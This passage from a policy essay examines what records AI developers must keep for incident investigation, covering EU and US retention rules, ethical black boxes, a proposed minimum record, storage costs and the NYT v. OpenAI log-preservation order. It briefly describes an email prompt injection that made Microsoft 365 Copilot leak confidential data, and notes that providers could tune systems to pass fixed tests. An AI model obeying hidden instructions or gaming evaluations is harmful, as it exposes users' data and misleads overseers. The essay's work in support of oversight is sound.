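If the patient had instead asked a general chatbot, which isn't high-risk, the AI Act's logging rules wouldn't apply. The family would depend on the rules for general-purpose models or, in the United States, on state law. The table shows what each set of rules would guarantee in December if nobody had recognised the incident before then.

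| Rules | Version | System prompt | Context | Old snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Version history, but perhaps not the version used that day | Only if it is in the technical documentation | No, after six months | No |
| Code of Practice | Model documentation, but not a link to the conversation | No | No | No |
| SB 53 | Public reports on major releases | No | No | No |
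| RAISE and SB 315 | No clear guarantee | No | No | No |

The company may still have everything, because it can keep more than the minimum. Article 19 might also require it to keep a triage system's records for more than six months, since the period has to suit the system's purpose. The draft European standard would strengthen the case for a longer period, because heart damage can be irreversible. The patient's phone may also hold a copy of the conversation, though not the system prompt or anything else the patient couldn't see.

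The last column is the hardest to fill. A longer retention period for logs could preserve the advice the patient received. But none of these laws clearly requires the firm to keep a working copy of the version it replaced on 1 March, so investigators may be unable to run a replay on it.

| Law | Who is covered | What they must log or keep | Minimum period | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Event logs, with fixed contents only for remote biometric identification | 6 months | Authorities, on a reasoned request |
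| AI Act, Article 18 | Providers of high-risk systems | Technical documentation | 10 years | Authorities |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | No specific records, but they must report and investigate serious incidents | None stated | Authorities receive the report |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers of systems listed in Annex III | No specific records, but they must explain decisions | None stated | The affected person receives an explanation, not the logs |
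| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk; the periods apply to signatories | Incident records and model documentation | 5 years and 10 years | AI Office and, for incident reports, national authorities where appropriate |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Full text of redacted safety documents | 5 years | The state receives incident reports |
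| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | No apparent duty to keep user logs | None apparent | The state receives incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | No apparent duty to keep user logs | None apparent | Independent auditors, from 2028 |

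## What records should developers have to keep?

Researchers have been proposing fuller records than the law requires since at least 2017, and they began with robots.

### The ethical black box

Winfield and Jirotka (2017) argued in *The case for an ethical black box* that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. The recorder would continuously store sensor readings and the machine's internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why the machine caused an accident. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) took up the proposal but left open what the box should record, how often, over what period, and how to protect privacy.

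*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for some of these records, covering robots that interact with people. The recorder can store what the sensors detect, the commands sent to the motors, what the motors then do, and a code for each decision with a reason such as "obstacle detected". By default it saves motor and sensor values every two seconds and perhaps a camera image every ten. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour.

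The draft would be poorly suited to investigating an update because it makes the robot's version number optional and provides only one record for it. Unless the manufacturer added its own field, a recorder could contain data from before and after an update with nothing to show which was which.

The idea has spread beyond robots. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) recommends it for AI systems in general, and for automated driving the recorder would record the driver's behaviour as well as the system's. The record is only part of the evidence. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) had volunteers act out an accident, which other volunteers investigated using witness interviews and the recorder's data.

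### Proposals for agents and chatbots

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start from the possible causes of an incident and work back to the records that would test each one. They distinguish three kinds of cause:

- **System factors** come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data, its system prompt and the code that connects the model to its tools.
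- **Contextual factors** come from the particular task, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a web page containing hidden instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

One incident can involve all three. In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public accounts don't show whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a user's request or recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. Ezell and colleagues would want the full logs, the model's written reasoning, and documentation of the defences before and after the fix. The written reasoning is imperfect evidence, since it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer.

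One proposal separates what a developer should report from what it should only retain. An incident report would name the exact model and system version, the tools involved and non-sensitive settings such as the random seed. The developer would also keep complete inputs and outputs for every component, the state of each tool before and after use, and a log of what changed in each new version, and would provide these to investigators on request.

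Sidhu and colleagues cover many of the same topics in their monitoring guidelines, but their change log also records changes to safety filters and tool access, and the approvals for each release, all with timestamps. This would help in a case such as the unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt, where investigators need to know who approved a change as well as what it did.

Abraham and Bucknall deal with a different question, which is when a developer should have to tell the public. They propose three triggers.

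| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a benchmark or in refusals, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the system again |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of fixed prompts move past a threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools or similar parts | Log and disclose the change within a fixed time |

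The first two triggers depend on thresholds, and Abraham and Bucknall offer their numbers only as illustrations. They also accept that a provider could tune its system to pass the chosen tests while its behaviour changed in ways those tests don't cover. Changing the tests regularly would reduce this problem but not remove it.

The component trigger is more useful for finding causes, because nobody has to judge in advance whether a change matters. But its list leaves out the weights, so a retrained model that stayed below both thresholds would apparently need no disclosure, even if it had become worse in some way the tests didn't measure. A safer rule would require developers to log every change, including changes to the weights, and would use the thresholds only to decide what else they must do.

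### A minimum record

Combining these proposals with the evidence that investigators lacked in earlier cases gives nine fields.

| Field | Question it answers | Closest existing proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version of every component | What was running? | Ezell and colleagues |
| Dated change log | What changed, and when? | Sidhu and colleagues |
| Who received which version, and when | Did the injured person meet the change, and who did not? | Partly Ezell and colleagues, through session identifiers |
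| Full input context, with the output | What did the system receive, and what did it do? | Ezell and colleagues |
| Settings and randomness | Can anyone repeat the run? | Ezell and colleagues |
| Tool calls and results | What did the system do outside the conversation, and what came back? | Ezell and colleagues |
| Human interventions | Did a person cause the harm or miss a chance to stop it? | *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* |
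| Exposure totals for each version | How often could the harm have occurred? | None |
| Working copy of each retired snapshot | Would the old version have done the same? | None as a duty |

The proposals are weakest on the last two. Sidhu and colleagues ask for the number of people affected and for error rates, but not for total use by version. Without that figure, nobody can turn a count of injuries into a rate, which was the problem with the 20 crashes after Tesla's Autopilot recall. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have access to the version involved in the incident, which is possible only if the developer still has it.

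The next table shows the completed record for two invented events. In the first, the triage chatbot advises the patient with chest pain. In the second, a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus after a remote agent makes a mistake much like the one in Austin.

| Field | Chatbot reply, 10 April | Robotaxi event, 12 January |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Model 14, system prompt 31, filter 9, medical guidelines of 2 April | Driving software 8.2, map of 9 January, remote-help software 3.0 |
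| Change log | 1 March: model 13 to 14. 20 March: filter 8 to 9 | 5 January: new prediction of other vehicles' movements |
| Who had what | This hospital from 1 March, two others from 15 March | This car from 7 January, 60 of 300 cars still on 8.1 |
| Input and output | The patient's messages, two pages of guidelines, the advice to wait | Sensor data for 30 seconds before and after, the planned path |
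| Settings | Temperature 0.3, saved random key | Planner settings, saved random key |
| Tool calls | A search for "chest pain", which returned the two pages | A request for remote help at 07:55:12 |
| Human interventions | A nurse opened the chat at 15:10 and sent nothing | The agent answered "no" at 07:55:19 |
| Exposure | 62,000 chats on model 14, of which 1,800 mention chest pain | 410,000 miles and 2,600 stopped buses on 8.2 |
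| Retired snapshot | Model 13, with its prompt and filter | Software 8.1, ready to run in a simulator |

With the first record, an investigator could give model 13 the same messages and guidelines many times and count how often it also tells the patient to wait. The change log shows a second possible cause, the new filter of 20 March, which the family's lawyer might otherwise never have heard of. The two other hospitals can serve as a comparison for the first two weeks of March.

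The exposure field is hard to define. Miles driven are a poor measure of how often a car could have passed a school bus illegally, and no developer can predict every harm that someone will later want to count. A developer could keep a random sample of ordinary use alongside the totals, so that investigators can later count things the totals left out.

### Recording all the time, and what it costs

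A flight recorder runs continuously and keeps the last 17 to 25 hours, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020). Triggers like those in a car's event data recorder suit crashes better than conversations, because a crash is much easier to detect than bad medical advice. Automated detection also misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

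Developers often object that continuous logging costs too much. For text, that is hard to believe. Suppose a company keeps 50 billion conversations averaging 10,000 bytes each, and storage costs $0.02 per gigabyte a month:

50 billion × 10,000 bytes = 500,000 gigabytes

500,000 × $0.02 = $10,000 a month, or $120,000 a year.

Including retrieved documents and images might multiply this by ten or more, and security, backups and search could cost more than the storage. The total would still be a small expense for a company with 50 billion conversations to store.

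The cost of keeping records depends far more on what a developer records than on how many users it has. Saving a random key for each reply takes a few bytes. Saving the probability of every candidate token, which would make some replays more precise, takes about 200,000 bytes per token if there are 100,000 candidates at two bytes each. If replies total 1,000 tokens per conversation, saving these probabilities would raise the yearly bill from $120,000 to about $2.4 billion. A developer could reasonably save them for only a small sample.

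Raw sensor data raises the same problem for vehicles. If a robotaxi's sensors produce one gigabyte a second for 16 hours a day, keeping the last 30 days for 1,000 cars would cost about $35 million a month at the same price. Keeping 20 one-minute clips per car per day would cost about $720,000 a month. It therefore makes sense for cars to log versions, decisions and commands continuously, and to save raw sensor data around triggers. The triggers should be broad, including hard braking, requests for remote help and complaints. The car should also save some clips at random, so that investigators have recordings of cars that waited for a bus as well as cars that passed it.

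Old snapshots are also cheap to store. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2,000 gigabytes, which costs $40 a month to store. Running it is more expensive, but a developer can leave it in storage until an investigator needs it. Some retired models remain available from other hosts. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's cloud service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic withdrew it from its own API. Such a copy is an imperfect substitute, because another host may use different filters.

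A better objection to keeping snapshots is security. A thief could steal any stored copy of the weights, and the developer may have retired that version because it was dangerous. That risk is a reason to keep the snapshot offline and let investigators test it on the developer's premises, not to delete it.

### The order to keep every chat

Privacy is the most serious objection to keeping full conversations, and a copyright case tested it. On 13 May 2025, the federal court in New York hearing The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete. Willison (2025) points out that the order covered even temporary chats and the outputs of paying API customers.

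OpenAI normally deletes such data within 30 days. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) called the demand an overreach that conflicted with its promises to users. The order exempted the business and university editions of ChatGPT, along with API customers whose contracts stop OpenAI from storing anything. OpenAI kept the preserved logs in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access.

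The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the company's duty to save new logs as of 26 September, after four and a half months. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to websites the news organisations had listed.

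The dispute then moved to who could see the logs. In January 2026 a judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million of its tens of billions of conversations, with identifying details removed (National Law Review, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). Only lawyers may see them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*.

In July the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for what one of their lawyers called "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). They also alleged that the sample was too heavily redacted to use, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*). In early November the court had still not ruled on the main copyright question (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included,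 against New York Times*).

The order was crude because it came late. By the time a court steps in, it may have to choose between saving everything and losing more evidence every day. If developers had to keep a limited record from the start, there would be less need for such orders.

The privacy objection is weaker in injury cases than in this one, because investigators need the harmed user's conversations, and the user or the family usually wants the company to keep them. But they may not ask in time. A company could let users mark a conversation for preservation, show the exact version on every transcript, and suspend deletion for an account as soon as anyone reports harm.

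A large sample of conversations without names may be enough to show whether a version raised the average risk. But suppose only one conversation in a million shows signs of a serious harm. A sample of 20 million would contain about 20 cases. If half the sample came from a new version that had doubled the rate, about 13 cases would come from that version and 7 from the old one. The 95% interval for the rate ratio would run from about 0.7 to 4.7, so investigators couldn't tell the doubling from chance. For harms this rare, the developer would have to count warning signs across all conversations and publish only the totals.

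Removing names doesn't fully protect privacy either. Sidhu and colleagues cite researchers who recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data. A long conversation about a personal crisis can also identify someone without naming them. But heavy redaction may remove the details that explain the harm.

### How long to keep each part

Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an incident needs investigation. They don't specify how long the period should be, but they cite as a model Anthropic's 2025 practice of keeping logs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detects a breach of its usage policies. They also suggest keeping logs longer where harm is more likely or more severe, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions.

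Keeping records for thirty days would not have helped the patient with chest pain, whose family complained after eight months. A separate period for each type of record makes more sense. Version histories and exposure totals contain little or no personal data, so developers could keep them for ten years, as the AI Act already requires for technical documentation. They should keep snapshots for at least as long as an injured person can sue. They could delete full conversations after a month or two in ordinary uses, but keep them for two or three years in medical and other high-risk uses, where harm may take that long to be discovered.

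Some business customers pay for a service that stores nothing. Ezell and colleagues accept that a thorough investigation may then be impossible and suggest strict conditions on who can have such contracts. A hospital's triage service should probably not qualify unless the hospital keeps the logs itself.

### Who holds the record, and who may search it

A developer that holds the only copy of a record can alter it. The draft standard for the ethical black box specifies that each entry carry a non-cryptographic checksum, a short code calculated from the entry's contents. This detects accidental damage but not deliberate editing, because anyone who changes the entry can calculate a new code.

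Sidhu and colleagues ask for logs in which unauthorised changes can be detected. One way to do this is a hash chain, in which the system calculates a cryptographic code for each entry from its contents and the previous entry's code. Changing an old entry therefore changes every code after it. The developer sends the latest code to a regulator each day, and if the developer later rewrites the log, its codes will no longer match those the regulator holds. The regulator never sees the conversations, and the developer can delete an expired conversation while leaving its code in the chain. The method can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it, or that the system recorded everything.

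This would let the data stay with the company, which is better for privacy than a central archive of everyone's chats. Who has the right to search it is a separate question. In the New York Times case, OpenAI offered to search the 20 million conversations itself and hand over only those involving the plaintiffs' works, but the court ordered it to produce the whole sample. National Law Review notes that when one side controls the search, the other may be unable to check whether the results are complete. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports a later accusation that OpenAI had concealed its search tools for two years. The accusation is unproven, but it shows why an opponent would worry about letting the company run the search.

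Investigators should be able to write their own queries and run them on the company's premises, or through a restricted interface like the one Ezell and colleagues propose for models. The system should log every query, including the company's own, because users have as much reason to care about contractors routinely reading their conversations as about a regulator occasionally doing so. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users sued OpenAI, alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

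### Trade secrets and the fear of lawsuits

Companies can protect most trade secrets by disclosing that a change was made without disclosing its contents. An entry such as "System prompt edited, 14 May, 03:15" gives a competitor almost no useful information, and the text of the edit can stay sealed until a court or regulator needs it. Disclosing a change to a safety filter could help someone get round it, so a short delay may be reasonable.

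Companies can object even to publishing version numbers, as the ruling on Tesla's crash reports showed. A regulator could replace the numbers with arbitrary labels and publish crashes and miles for "release A" and "release B". This would still reveal which releases did worse, which companies may also want to keep confidential, but the public needs that information more than any other.

Companies have good reason to fear that keeping records will lead to lawsuits. Ezell and colleagues observe that uncertainty about liability discourages companies from documenting incidents fully. Thorough logs give a company's opponents evidence, and a company that routinely deletes its logs may escape any penalty. Logs can also clear a company, for example by showing that a driver pressed the accelerator, but the company can't know in advance whether they will help or hurt it.

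One argument for making logs compulsory is that if only careful companies keep them, those companies bear the legal risk while their less careful rivals avoid it. Requiring every company to keep logs removes that disadvantage, particularly if losing a required record counts against the company in court.

### Where to start

The component versions, the change log, the list of who received which version and the exposure totals cost the least to record. A developer that releases software in an orderly way probably has most of this already, and none of it requires reading anyone's conversations. A regulator could combine these four fields with a count of injuries to calculate a rate ratio for every update. Random keys and stored snapshots add little to the cost, although access to the snapshots will be contentious.

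Full context, tool results and raw sensor data are contested because they contain details of people's private lives or take up a lot of storage. Records of human interventions can also expose the nurses and remote agents who intervened to blame for a badly designed system. These fields matter most for showing that a change caused a particular harm. A regulator could require the uncontested fields from every developer now, and require the contested ones first from developers of medical services, robotaxis and AI agents that can spend money.
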